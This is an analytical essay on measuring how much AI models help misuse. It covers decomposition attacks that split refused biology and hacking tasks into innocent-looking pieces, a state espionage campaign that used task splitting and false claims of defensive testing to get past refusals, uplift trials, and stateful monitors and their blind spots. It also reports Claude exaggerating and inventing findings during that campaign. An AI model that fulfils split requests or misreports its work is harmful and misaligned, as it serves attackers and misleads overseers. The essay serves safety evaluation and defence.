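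A useful test question must meet three conditions. First, it must be too hard for the weak model. Many existing tests are too easy. Qwen2.5-7B, the small model used as the weak one, could do over 90% of the tasks in HarmBench, a widely used collection of harmful requests. Second, the strong model must refuse the question, or the attacker could simply ask that model directly. WMDP fails this condition, since two Claude models answered more than 99.9% of its questions. Third, a strong model without safety training must be able to answer the question. If no model could, a failed attack would not show whether the safeguards worked.

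Brown and colleagues started with 4,800 candidate questions. They kept those on which several strong models without safety training agreed about the answer, then those that Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused, and then those that weaker models got wrong in at least four of five runs. That left 50 biology questions, about 1% of the candidates. An appendix describes three rounds with 7,500 candidates in all, which would make the share smaller. The team shares the questions only under controlled access.

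The difficulty filter is less strict than it sounds. A model that guessed at random among four options would get at least four of five attempts wrong 63% of the time. The filter mostly removes questions that weak models know the answer to and keeps those they guess on. When Qwen2.5-7B later tried the 50 questions without help from a strong model, it got between 28% and 33% right, not far above the 25% expected by chance.

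### GPT-5's answers and the right comparison

Brown and colleagues define the misuse rate as the share of harmful tasks that an attacker completes, which in this test is the share of questions answered correctly. Uplift is the misuse rate with the strong model's help minus the weak model's rate without it.

When the researchers asked GPT-5 the questions directly, it answered only 1.3% correctly, because it refused almost all of them and refusals counted as wrong answers. When the weak model could use GPT-5's answers to the divided questions, the misuse rate was 45.3% with an existing version of the attack and 50.6% with the team's improved version.

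Someone whom GPT-5 refuses can still guess or ask the weak model, and get about 30% of the questions right. Those figures are roughly 15 to 21 percentage points above that baseline, and this difference is the uplift from GPT-5's help. The larger gap of 44 to 49 points between those figures and 1.3% doesn't measure uplift, but it does show how badly refusals predict what an attacker can find out.

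Even the smaller figure is uncertain, because with 50 questions a score near 50% has a margin of error of about 14 points. Repeating the test on the same questions reduces the randomness in the model's answers but doesn't make up for having so few questions. The team also chose the questions because weak models failed on them, so the average uplift over all harmful questions would probably be lower.

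Two further results suggest that the gain came from GPT-5's knowledge and had little to do with working in steps. The 28% to 33% range comes from runs in which the weak model also worked in steps but answered every question itself. On WMDP questions, which a strong model will answer directly, dividing the question lowered the score. In tests with another strong model, GPT-4.1, the misuse rate rose with the number of answers, so a cap on questions might limit the uplift, at least for someone with a single account.

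The team also tried 15 cybersecurity questions and found less uplift, partly because the strong models refused fewer of these questions, which left fewer refusals for an attacker to get around.

### Uplift shrinks when free models improve

Brown and colleagues repeated the biology test with four downloadable models that are far more capable than the baseline, Qwen2.5-7B. The table shows the percentage of questions that each model answered correctly on its own and with a strong model's answers to divided questions.

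| Downloadable model | Alone | With GPT-5's answers | With Gemini 2.5's answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B | 73 | 73 | 85 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 68 | 78 | 88 |
| Kimi K2 | 50 | 76 | 83 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 34 | 71 | 81 |

GPT-5's help did not raise the score of Qwen3-235B, which scored much higher alone than the small model had with GPT-5's help. Gemini 2.5's help still raised Qwen3-235B's score by 12 points. The gains for Kimi K2 and Llama look much larger, but these two models refused some of the questions, which lowered their unaided scores. Someone using a copy with its safety training removed would start from a higher score and gain less.

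Most of these questions no longer meet the first condition for a person who can run Qwen3-235B, because they aren't too hard without help. An uplift figure therefore goes out of date quickly. A company that measured 20 points against last year's free models could find that the same safeguards now protect much less because the information has become available elsewhere. It could also find that they protect more, if its own new model knows things that no free model does. Brown and colleagues point out that a company's service may provide uplift even to someone who has a copy of the same model, because the service runs faster or comes with better tools.

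### What multiple-choice tests leave out

A multiple-choice question lists the right answer alongside the wrong ones. Recognising the correct step in that list is easier than thinking of it unaided, which a real task requires.

Real tasks also tend to have many steps. Suppose a project needs ten correct decisions and someone makes each one independently, with no chance to notice a mistake. At 30% accuracy, the chance of getting all ten right is about 6 in a million. At 50.6%, it is about 1 in 900. The second chance is almost 190 times the first, but the person would nearly always fail in both cases. People can check their work and try again, so real projects would succeed more often than these figures suggest, but a gain of 20 points on separate questions still can't be read as a gain of 20 points on a whole task.

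The tests also don't cover materials, equipment and practical skill. Brown and colleagues describe the weak model as a cheap but imperfect substitute for a person who isn't an expert. They assume an attacker with moderate knowledge of the field. A beginner might not know what to ask or might misunderstand the answers, while an expert might need only one fact. Researchers can measure these differences in trials with people.

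The answer key is another source of error. Brown and colleagues treated an answer as correct if several strong models agreed on it. Models are often trained on similar texts and can share a mistake, so an attack could count as a success even if the attacker learned something false.

### Agents that carry out the pieces

Some of these gaps are smaller in tests of agents, since an agent has to carry out the task rather than just pick an option. *Hidden in Plain Sight* (Kothamasu, Smith and Yadav, 2026) introduces DecompBench, a benchmark of 253 harmful tasks in a simulated company. The tasks involve databases, messages, code and stored files, and nearly half concern financial crime or tampering with audit records. An agent fully succeeds only if it makes every change the task requires. Automatic rules check about three-quarters of these changes, and a language model helps judge the rest.

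The researchers tested seven agents, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5. Each agent received every task once whole and once split into an average of six pieces, with no memory of the earlier pieces. The table lists Qwen3-Coder-30B, a small downloadable model that refused much less often from the start, separately from the other six agents.

| Result | Whole task | Divided task |
|---|---|---|
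| Refusals, six agents | 88.3–96.4% | 5.5–16.6% |
| Full success, six agents | 2.8% or less | 42.7–68.3% |
| Refusals, Qwen3-Coder-30B | 23.8% | 1.8% |
| Full success, Qwen3-Coder-30B | 15.7% | 32.0% |

A divided task counts toward the refusal rate if the agent refused at least one piece of it. Most of the remaining failures were ordinary mistakes. GPT-5.6 Sol completed fewer divided tasks than the smaller GPT-5-mini, and Claude Opus 5 completed fewer than the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. Kothamasu and colleagues attribute this to overthinking. A lower success rate therefore doesn't prove that a model has better safeguards.

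The pieces were designed to look harmless, and three safety filters that saw each piece alone rated about 97% of them as benign. If each piece had an independent 3% chance of looking suspicious, about 17% of six-piece tasks would contain at least one suspicious piece. The agents refused no more often than that, so they may have been reacting to the occasional suspicious piece without recognising the task as a whole.

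These results are good evidence that recent models' refusals depend heavily on seeing the whole task, but weaker evidence of uplift. As a baseline, Kothamasu and colleagues used an 8-billion-parameter Llama model without safety training. It refused nothing and completed none of the tasks, but they gave it only whole tasks. The pieces are easier, and nobody tested how many of them this model could do.

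Qwen3-Coder-30B is a better baseline because anyone can download it, and it completed 32% of the divided tasks. The other six agents completed 11 to 36 percentage points more. Even that difference may overstate what they add, because one of the six, GLM-5.3, can also be downloaded. Someone with enough computing power to run it could get a success rate within the top group's range without using any company's service.

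The benchmark also doesn't show how often attackers would do as well outside a simulation. Real companies use different software, and their staff might notice an altered record. The larger models were tested only once, though repeated runs with the smaller ones gave similar results.

### Two documented cases

Public reports of real attacks rarely include enough detail to show whether someone divided a task or how much the answers helped. Kothamasu and colleagues cite two well-known incidents as signs that attacks using divided tasks have begun, but one fits that description much better than the other.

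On 1 January 2025, a US soldier shot himself in a Tesla Cybertruck outside the Trump hotel in Las Vegas just before it exploded. Seven people had minor injuries. Police said he had used ChatGPT to look up explosive targets, the speed of certain ammunition and whether fireworks were legal in Arizona, according to Fortune's *Man who exploded Tesla Cybertruck outside Trump hotel used ChatGPT* (2025). The question about fireworks would seem ordinary by itself, but not all of his questions would. ABC News' *Las Vegas Cybertruck explosion suspect used ChatGPT to plan attack* (2025) reports that he also asked about explosives and what would set them off.

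The sheriff said there was "clear evidence" that ChatGPT helped with the planning. This shows that the attacker used ChatGPT, but it is harder to show that ChatGPT made the attacker more capable. In a statement quoted by Police1, a news site for police officers, OpenAI said that the answers contained information already available on the internet and came with warnings against harmful or illegal activities. OpenAI has an interest in saying so. If this is true, a search engine could have provided the same facts, and ChatGPT may have saved the attacker some time without making the attack much more likely to succeed.

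In the second case, the attackers deliberately divided the work. In September 2025, Anthropic detected a hacking campaign against about 30 organisations, including technology companies and government agencies, and confirmed that a handful of intrusions succeeded. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes the campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group using Claude Code, the company's coding agent. The group's software kept track of the overall attack and gave Claude separate technical tasks that each looked legitimate on their own.

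Besides dividing up the work, the hackers falsely told Claude that they worked for legitimate cybersecurity firms and that it was taking part in defensive testing. Anthropic calls this role-play the key to getting Claude to cooperate, so the case can't show how well dividing the work would have worked without the lie.

Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80% to 90% of the tactical work. A state-sponsored group presumably could have broken into some of these organisations anyway, so Claude probably helped by increasing the number of targets the group could attack. If people supplied only 10% to 20% of the effort, the same staff could in principle attack five to ten times as many targets. The real gain was likely smaller, because the hackers had to check Claude's results. Claude often exaggerated its findings and sometimes invented them, claiming for example to have obtained passwords that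 didn't work.

The evidence comes from Anthropic, whose product the group misused, and the company could see only what happened on its own service. Anthropic eventually detected the espionage group from its sustained pattern of activity and banned the accounts as it identified them over the next ten days. Its later report, *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (Anthropic, 2026), describes other operations that it disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026 in seven areas, including fraud, surveillance and biological misuse.

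## Measuring the total help a person receives

Adding up the scores for separate answers can greatly understate or overstate the total help a person receives, depending on how the project's steps fit together.

### Ten steps that must all succeed

Suppose a project has ten necessary steps, and someone has a 70% chance of getting each one right. If the steps are independent, the chance of finishing is 0.7 to the tenth power, or 2.8%. If an AI model raises the chance of success on each step to 80%, the chance of finishing rises to 10.7%, almost four times as high.

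A reviewer who assesses each answer separately would miss much of this. Help with a single step raises the chance of finishing only from 2.8% to 3.2%, a gain of 0.4 percentage points. Ten such gains add up to 4 points, about half of the 7.9 points gained from help with all ten steps, because help with one step is worth more to someone who is more likely to complete the other nine.

Adding up the gains on each step can also overstate the help. If one of the ten steps stays at 5% whatever help the person gets, raising the other nine from 70% to 80% adds up to 90 points of improvement, but the chance of completing the project rises only from 0.2% to 0.7%. Even if a model made those nine steps certain to succeed, the person would have only a 5% chance of completing the project. Adding can also count the same help twice when answers repeat one another, since two good explanations of the same step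 may help no more than one.

Small amounts of help therefore compound over many steps, but one hard step caps the chance of finishing. The ratio alone does not show this cap, because the chance more than triples in both examples.

Both examples assume that the steps are independent, but in real projects they seldom are, because someone who is careful at one step is probably careful at the next. In the extreme case, the same 70% of people succeed at every step, so 70% finish, and help that raises this to 80% adds only 10 points because the gains don't compound. Retries also matter. If a person can notice failures and try each of ten independent steps up to three times, with a 70% chance of success per try without help and 80% with it, they would finish 76% of the time without help and 92% of the time with it.

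### A trial that counts who finishes

A randomised trial avoids these calculations. Researchers randomly assign people to do a task with or without AI, let them ask as many questions as they like, and count how many finish. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial of this kind with 153 people who had little laboratory experience. Earlier laboratory studies, such as the Los Alamos pilot in *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025), had ten participants or fewer.

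The 153 participants had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025. They worked on five tasks that together model how a laboratory makes a virus from its genetic sequence. The comparison group could use search engines, videos, textbooks and online forums (without posting), but the team blocked all AI tools, including the AI summaries in search results. The other group had the same resources plus models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with their safety filters off. Its members sent an average of 23 prompts a day, or roughly 850 each over the trial.

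The main outcome was completing all three core tasks, which 5 of 76 people did without AI and 4 of 77 did with it. The 95% confidence interval in the table is a range calculated by a method that would capture the true difference in 95% of such trials.

| Outcome | Internet only | Internet and AI | Difference in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three core tasks | 6.6% | 5.2% | −1.4 (−9.9 to 6.9) |
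| Cell culture (core) | 55.3% | 68.8% | 13.6 (−1.8 to 28.1) |
| Molecular cloning (core) | 18.4% | 15.6% | −2.8 (−14.9 to 9.2) |
| Virus production (core) | 11.8% | 18.2% | 6.3 (−5.2 to 17.8) |
| Measuring small volumes of liquid | 77.6% | 81.8% | 4.2 (−8.6 to 16.9) |
| Measuring RNA | 6.6% | 10.4% | 3.8 (−5.6 to 13.4) |

Every interval includes zero, so none of these differences is statistically significant, but the models may still have had an effect. For the three core tasks together, the results are compatible with a loss of 10 points or a gain of 7, which would double the success rate. The success rate with AI was 0.79 times the rate without it, with an interval from 0.24 to 2.62.

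The trial was too small to detect an effect reliably when successes were so rare. The team had planned for success rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it, but the tasks proved much harder. At the rate they saw, they had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds, which would be a rise from 6.6% to about 12%.

The result is still useful because it makes a large effect unlikely. Biology experts and forecasters with strong records had predicted 12% without AI and 27% with it, a 15-point gain that is well above the top of the interval. METR (2026), an AI testing group whose researcher helped lead the trial, reports that several people lowered their estimates of the risk somewhat after seeing the result.

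There are also signs of a smaller benefit. The AI group finished cell culture about six days sooner on average. Among the 128 people who attended nearly every session, 79.7% succeeded at it with AI and 62.5% without, a significant difference. After seeing the results, the team designed an analysis that pooled all five tasks and estimated that AI made success at a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with a range from 0.74 to 2.62. At 21 of 22 intermediate steps, more people in the AI group reached the step. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because anyone who reaches a late step has also passed the earlier ones, so the 22 comparisons largely count the same people.

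The largest gain was on the easiest core task, but it did little to raise completion of the whole sequence because few people got through the other two tasks, as we would expect if a hard step limits the total. The results also show that people who succeeded at one task were more likely to succeed at another. Only people who had succeeded at cell culture could attempt virus production, so completing the core sequence meant succeeding at both virus production and cloning. If success at those two tasks were independent, 2.2% of the internet-only group would have done both, but 6.6% did. That 6.6% is only five people, so the comparison is rough.

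The trial could understate or overstate the help that a real attacker would get. Participants received a working laboratory and a stock of materials, and did the tasks separately, so the trial didn't test whether AI helps people set up a laboratory, obtain materials or combine the tasks. Many participants in the AI group also underused the models, and 40% never uploaded an image. But heavier users didn't do significantly better at cell culture, so more prompts alone may not have helped.

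### Tests on paper and with newer models

AI makes a much larger difference when the work is on a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave novices eight sets of biology problems and found that those with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (interval 2.63 to 6.87). The models alone often did better than the novices using them, so participants weren't getting all the help available. Participants had up to 13 hours for the longest tasks, and 89.6% had little difficulty getting dual-use information despite the models' safeguards. The contrast with the laboratory trial fits the idea that hands-on steps limit the total help a person receives, although the two studies also differed in their tasks and models.

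AI developers have also run smaller trials. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (July 2025) listed such a trial for only one of seven companies, Anthropic. Anthropic's April 2026 system card (a safety report published with a model) for Claude Mythos Preview describes a trial in which biologists with PhD-level training had 16 hours to write a complete laboratory protocol for a known but difficult procedure. Graders checked 18 points where a mistake would make the whole procedure fail.

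The 12 people who used Mythos Preview made an average of 4.3 critical mistakes, about a third fewer than the 6.6 made by the 10 who used an older model, Claude Opus 4.6. They also did significantly better than six people with only the internet. But nobody wrote a complete protocol, and the best attempt still had two critical mistakes, so a lower average does not necessarily mean that anyone has a working protocol. The averages are also noisy because the groups were small. In an earlier trial, people using Opus 4.5, the predecessor of Opus 4.6, averaged 5.6 mistakes, fewer than the Opus 4.6 group, though they had four days to fit in the work instead of three.

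Newer models have done better on a defensive exercise about protecting rice from an imagined engineered disease. In the June 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic reports that six biologists each worked with an expert in using AI models. Two of the three teams with a general microbiologist beat all three teams with a plant disease specialist. The teams had 16 hours, and graders estimated that the work would have taken an average of 72.5 working days without AI. No team worked without AI to test that estimate.

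When Anthropic repeated the exercise for the September 2026 system card on Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, the specialists scored slightly higher, but graders couldn't reliably tell the two kinds of team apart. Seven of nine participants thought the task would have been impossible without the model. These results suggest that AI can now replace some specialist knowledge in planning, but they don't show whether the plans would work in a laboratory.

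Large laboratory trials can't keep up with new models. METR counted four major releases during the eight-week trial, which cost $1.9 million. Companies often have only days or weeks between finishing a model and planning its release, so METR proposes running such trials about twice a year and using them to check the quicker tests. This would work only for models whose safeguards the company can still tighten after release, which it can't do once people have downloaded the model.

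### Which baseline to use

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues compared using three companies' models with using the internet without AI, so they measured the models' combined effect. A company could instead measure how much its own model helps people who already have its competitors' models. That added help may be close to zero even when AI as a whole makes a large difference.

Suppose 10 of 100 people finish a project with a search engine. With any one of three similar AI models, 30 finish. With any two, 31 finish, and with all three, 32 finish. If each company compares its model with everything else on the market, each finds an uplift of 1 point, for a total of 3. The actual uplift from AI is 22 points, from 10 to 32. If each company instead compares its model with the search engine, each finds 20 points, for a total of 60, which is far too high.

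The 1-point figure helps a company decide whether withdrawing its model would prevent harm while the other models stay available. A government estimating how much AI has raised the risk needs the 22-point figure. If all three companies report only the 1-point figure, each can truthfully call its uplift small, and nobody reports the increase their models cause together.

Small increases in help can also add up over time. If each new model adds 2 points over its predecessor, ten releases add 20 points, even though no single release looks important. Anthropic avoided this problem with Mythos Preview by comparing the model with tools available in 2023. But with a fixed comparison date, some of the measured uplift may already be available elsewhere, as in Brown and colleagues' biology test.

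### Turning evidence into thresholds

A safety framework is a company's policy on which capabilities require which protections. Anthropic's framework sets a threshold for models that can "significantly help" people with basic technical training to make and use known biological or chemical weapons that could cause catastrophic damage. A higher threshold covers new weapons. No trial measures "significantly help" directly, so the company decides which results would count as evidence.

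Experts rated the uplift from Mythos Preview on a scale from 0 to 4, where 2 means that the model saves an expert meaningful time. A median of 2 counted as a meaningful signal for the lower threshold. For the higher threshold, at least a third of the experts, and no fewer than three, had to give a 4. The median was 2 and nobody gave a 4. Anthropic still found it hard to be confident about the lower threshold, but applied the protections that go with it.

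The higher threshold also referred to significant help. Anthropic acknowledged that, read literally, this wording already covered many models because they made people generally more productive. By June the company had changed the wording so that a model crosses the higher threshold if it can replace the scarce specialists a team would otherwise have to recruit. Anthropic decided that Mythos 5 did not meet this standard, but called the judgment "much less clear and obvious" than for earlier models.

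The new definition works well when a project has a hard step, because many small time savings don't cross the threshold if the team still needs a specialist. It works less well when those savings compound. Anthropic thought Mythos 5 could probably speed up expert teams and materially raise their chances of success without replacing most kinds of specialist, which is uplift in the ordinary sense. The company still restricted access to the model's advanced biology abilities, which was sensible given this gap in the definition.

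Even a clear trial result wouldn't directly measure the change in real-world risk. Forecasters in the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* expected that if a future version of the laboratory trial found a fivefold uplift, a human-caused outbreak would be about twice as likely. These forecasts are judgments, but it makes sense that the risk would rise less than the trial score, since an attacker also has to do things that the trial leaves out.

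### Counting the effort that safeguards impose

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) distinguishes cases that rely on a model's lack of dangerous abilities from those that rely on safeguards. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) shows how a developer could argue that safeguards are enough.

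They measure safeguards by the time it takes to get past them. Paid testers try to get a set of harmful requests answered, and the developer records the total time needed for each number of answers. The developer then adds this time to the time that the project would take with an unprotected model. If someone makes Q requests a day and getting past the safeguards for r requests takes E(r) days, then

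p_safeguarded(r/Q + E(r)) = p_unprotected(r/Q)

where p is the chance of success after the number of days in brackets. In other words, the person reaches the same chance of success but later, and some people will give up first. The yearly risk is the number of attempts, multiplied by the average chance of success and the damage per success. The chance of success is averaged over how long people are willing to keep trying.

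Suppose a project takes 60 requests. At two a day, it lasts 30 days with an unprotected model, and getting past the safeguards adds 60 days. Ten people attempt it each year, and anyone who persists long enough has a 20% chance of success. All the figures in the table are invented.

| Situation | Days needed | Share who persist | Successes per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assistant not released | 120 | 5% | 0.1 |
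| Released without safeguards | 30 | 50% | 1.0 |
| Released with safeguards | 90 | 10% | 0.2 |

The safeguards reduce the uplift from 0.9 extra successes a year to 0.1. But if 20% of people, rather than 10%, were willing to persist for 90 days, the uplift would be 0.3. Experts have to estimate that share with little data, and Clymer and colleagues call their calculation a toy model with highly uncertain inputs. The calculation also assumes that AI affects the risk only by changing how long a project takes, which fits poorly if an AI makes a previously impossible step possible.

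The method works best for projects that need help over a long period, because the developer then has time to react. In one simulation where all safeguards failed at once, the risk took three months to exceed the limit. Clymer and colleagues imagine a developer that promises to fix such problems within one month. They acknowledge that the argument is hard to make when a few requests are enough to cause serious harm.

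### Sessions, accounts and providers

Both Anthropic's evaluations and the example safety case measure the total help a person receives across sessions. Anthropic states that it studies long, multi-step tasks instead of single answers, and its trial participants could keep asking questions for hours. In the safety case, testers may split a request and combine parts of the replies from any number of interactions, so the measured time accounts for decomposition attacks.

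Accounts matter less in a capability trial, which is run with the safeguards off to measure how much the model could help. The safety case includes them through a separate test, which estimates how much time an attacker loses to account bans and identity checks. The developer adds this time to the total. However, the calculation covers only one inexperienced person with less than $30,000, and it treats every attempt as independent. It doesn't cover a group whose members each ask for a different part, and whether a service could detect such a group depends on its monitoring.

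Neither approach adds up help from several providers. Anthropic's trials measure what its own models add. Clymer and colleagues let testers use other companies' models, but their final figure is the extra risk from releasing one assistant. If ten companies each accepted 0.1 extra successes a year, the total could reach one extra success a year while every company stayed within its limit.

A larger trial could measure both the total help a person receives and each company's share of it. METR notes that most of a trial's costs are fixed and that adding another AI model for participants is straightforward. One group could work without AI, another with a single company's models, and a third with every available model. The trial would need far more than 153 people because the difference between the two AI groups would probably be small.

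## Monitoring that judges requests together

A trial can measure how much help a model could give, but once the model is on sale, the company has to notice when someone is getting that help for a harmful project. A stateless monitor judges each request alone, so it can miss a task split across several requests. A stateful monitor also takes earlier requests into account, much as some laws require banks to add up a customer's transactions.

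### The parts of a stateful monitor

The simplest way to group requests is by account. A service can also group similar requests from different accounts. This may reveal several accounts used for the same project, but it may also group students who have the same homework.

The monitor then needs a record of each group that is short enough for a model to read. *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse* describes a monitor that scores every prompt for harmfulness and keeps each user's 30 highest-scoring ones. *Monitoring computer use via hierarchical summarization* (Sumers, Agarwal and colleagues at Anthropic, 2025) describes one that uses summaries instead. A model shortens each interaction, which may be hundreds of thousands of tokens (word fragments) long, to a summary of a few hundred tokens. It then condenses hundreds of these summaries, usually from a single user, into a report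 on what that user has been doing.

Next, the monitor scores the record. A language model can read it and give a verdict, or software can add up the scores of separate requests. Suppose a service refuses any request that scores above 0.9 for suspicion and reviews any group of requests whose five highest scores add up to more than 2. The service would answer five requests that score 0.5 each, but their total of 2.5 would trigger a review. Lowering either threshold would catch more misuse but also flag more innocent people.

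Finally, the service has to decide how to respond to a flag. It can ask the user what the work is for, refuse the request, have an employee read the record, or suspend the account. Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* mentions a narrower option, switching off one tool for accounts that show signs of misuse. Answering a question is little trouble for an honest user, but the answer alone proves nothing. The hackers in the 2025 espionage campaign claimed to be doing defensive testing.

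### What one user's record adds

The 2025 study that measured uplift from divided questions also tested how well monitors detect them. The harmful prompts were pieces of questions that leading models refuse, and the harmless ones were pieces of WMDP questions, which those models answer. Llama Guard, a widely used safety filter, judged the prompts one at a time and did little better than guessing (AUC 0.60). Training it on examples of the attack raised its AUC to 0.76.

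Giving the trained filter each user's record raised its AUC only from 0.76 to 0.79. The records raised the AUC of a much larger model, Llama 3 70B, from 0.71 to 0.86. At 0.86, the model ranks an innocent user as more suspicious than a malicious one in about 14 of 100 pairs. The larger model probably gained more because finding a pattern across 30 prompts takes more reasoning than judging one.

When the researchers set the record-based monitor to find 90% of malicious users, 81% to 87% of its flags were still wrong, which is a precision of 13% to 19%. The paper's table labels the share of wrong flags "FPR", a term that normally means the share of innocent users flagged. Judging prompts separately was far less precise when harmful prompts were rare. With 1 harmful prompt in 1,000, its precision was 0.3%, compared with 13.9% for the record-based monitor.

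These figures don't apply directly to a real service. The harmless prompts in the test dealt with the same subjects as the harmful ones, whereas most customers ask about other subjects, so their requests should be easier to clear. But malicious users are much rarer among real customers than in the test, which lowers precision.

### Comparing different accounts

Several of the same researchers later built a monitor that checks requests across accounts (Brown, Bhargav and colleagues, 2026, *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks*). It first gives every request a quick suspicion score and groups it with similar requests. A second model reads the most suspicious requests in a group only if the latest one looks suspicious enough or the group has collected enough evidence. As a result, about 99% of traffic has almost no extra delay.

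The team hid simulated hacking campaigns among recorded conversations with coding agents and web chatbots. It compared the new monitor with one that reads a single conversation at a time.

| Benign conversations per harmful one | Monitor | Campaigns caught | Benign conversations refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Single conversation | 75.0% | 2.72% |
| 10 | Across accounts | 81.1–87.2% | 2.35–3.09% |
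| 100 | Single conversation | 55% | 1.47% |
| 100 | Across accounts | 65.8% | 1.47% |

A campaign counts as caught if the monitor denies any one of its harmful requests, so some of the work may already be done by then. The new monitor also caught campaigns about 30% earlier. At a more sensitive setting, with 100 benign conversations per harmful one, it caught 85.0% of campaigns and refused 4.30% of benign conversations. The single-conversation monitor would have had to refuse 9.01% of benign conversations to catch as many campaigns.

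Comparing accounts clearly helps, but it still leads to many refusals for ordinary users. In a test with 27,200 benign conversations, a refusal rate of 1.47% means about 400 refusals, and 4.30% means almost 1,200. The monitor's advantage also narrowed as the share of benign traffic grew, and a real service probably has far more than 100 benign conversations for each harmful one.

Six testers then spent two months attacking successive versions of the monitor, and the team used the results to improve it. To the researchers' surprise, the monitor also helped against ordinary jailbreaks, because people tended to reuse versions of the same prompt across accounts. Brown and colleagues say that their monitor does not solve the problem.

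### Whether the warning comes in time

A warning that comes after someone has sent off stolen data is too late to prevent the loss, though it can still lead to a ban. Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi (2026), in *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark*, therefore measured when monitors raise the alarm as well as whether they do. The Oxford researchers assembled about 6,200 transcripts of AI agents at work and tested 17 monitor configurations on them. Some transcripts involve malicious instructions hidden in material the agent reads. The results below cover the other kind, in which the user splits up a harmful task.

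For each harmful transcript, the researchers marked a harm window, which runs from when the agent first commits to something harmful until it carries out the overall goal. In one example, the agent commits to sending a fraudulent email at message 25 and mails out the stolen passwords at message 68. A first warning between those messages counts as well timed, while one at message 1 is too early and one at message 71 is too late. The typical window for a divided task is ten messages long.

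The four monitors in the table all used Gemma 4 26B. For the last two columns, each monitor could flag at most 10% of benign transcripts.

| What the monitor judged | AUC | Harmful transcripts flagged | First flag inside the window |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent's latest message alone | 0.90 | 78% | 33% |
| The intent of all messages so far | 0.96 | 96% | 17% |
| The agent's latest action, given the earlier messages | 0.95 | 94% | 43% |
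| Key passages quoted from the earlier messages | 0.95 | 93% | 50% |

A monitor can have an AUC of 0.95 and still time its flags poorly, because the AUC doesn't measure where in a transcript the flag falls. A monitor that flagged every harmful transcript at its first message and never flagged a benign one would have a perfect AUC of 1 and a timing score of zero.

Almost all the badly timed flags came too early. Pramod and colleagues examined 21 of them and found that many concerned preparatory steps that did no direct harm. In one case, the transcript contained nothing harmful up to the flag. Some flags were only slightly early, so allowing four extra messages before the window raised the timing scores of five monitors by 14 to 27 percentage points. The monitor that judged intent often flagged the user's request just before the agent agreed to it. After an adjustment for this, it did about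 as well as the monitor that judged actions.

The effect of an early flag depends on what the service does with it. If the flag only starts a closer review, being a few messages early is an advantage. If the service blocks the user, it may be stopping someone who has done nothing wrong yet, and it will have difficulty explaining why.

The timing scores are also uncertain. The researchers chose each monitor's best threshold using the same transcripts they scored it on, and using separate transcripts to choose it lowered Gemma's scores by about 12 points on average. A language model marked where the harm began in each transcript. When a second model marked 40 of the transcripts, the two chose exactly the same message only 67.5% of the time, so some flags may count as early because the mark is in the wrong place.

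The team also made versions of the transcripts in which the agent refuses the first harmful step. With most models, the monitors that judged actions still flagged 28% to 48% of these. Pramod and colleagues count these flags as false alarms, since the agent did no harm, and consider them an ethical problem for users. That makes sense for a monitor meant to stop the agent, but one that keeps a record of each user might reasonably include refused requests, because they are still evidence of what the user wanted.

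### Ten malicious accounts in a million

Flagging 10% of benign transcripts, as this benchmark allows, would overwhelm a large service, and even a much lower rate produces mostly false alarms when misuse is rare. If 10 of a million accounts are malicious, a monitor that detects 95% of malicious accounts and wrongly flags 1% of the others will flag 9 or 10 malicious accounts and about 10,000 innocent ones. Suspending every flagged account would then lock out roughly a thousand innocent customers for each malicious one.

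The usual reply is staged review, in which a quick check covers every account and slower, more careful checks cover only the accounts it flags. Suppose a second check is as accurate as the first and makes its mistakes independently of it.

| Stage | Accounts flagged | Malicious accounts among them | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| First check | about 10,010 | 9.5 | 0.1% |
| Second check | about 109 | 9.0 | 8% |

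At ten minutes per account, an employee would need almost 1,700 hours to review everyone flagged by the first check, but only about 18 hours to review those left after the second. Adding the second check slightly raises the chance of missing a malicious account, since both checks must now flag an account before an employee reviews it.

Real checks are unlikely to be independent. If the first model flags a vaccine researcher's questions, the second probably will too. If the second check cleared only 80% of the false alarms, about 2,000 innocent accounts would remain, and reviewing them would take over 330 hours. The second check therefore needs information the first one lacked, such as a longer history of the user's activity or an explanation of the work.

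Staging also lets the service match its response to the strength of the evidence. A flag that is right once in a thousand times justifies another automatic check, which the user never notices. If a flag is right 8% of the time, it is reasonable to ask the user a question or have a person review the case, but not to suspend the account. An account should lose access only after someone has read the evidence, and its owner should be able to appeal.

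Sumers and colleagues describe a similar sequence that they built at Anthropic for a feature that lets Claude operate a computer. Clicking a button on a website could be part of testing the site or part of a click farm, which defrauds advertisers with fake clicks, and only the wider pattern shows which. Reviewers start with a summary of the user's activity. If it suggests a violation, they read the interactions it cites and a random sample of others. A confirmed violation can lead to a warning or a ban.

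This works only if the summaries are reliable. Anthropic's staff compared summaries of single interactions with the originals and judged 96% accurate enough and 98% complete enough. The remaining few percent could matter for an individual user, which is a good reason for reviewers to read the originals before acting. The system also flagged attempts to buy ingredients for explosives, though its instructions hadn't specifically mentioned them. Apart from known testers, the worst behaviour the team had seen by February 2025 was a limited amount of advertising spam. That is reassuring about the feature's early months, but it also means there was little serious misuse on which to judge the system.

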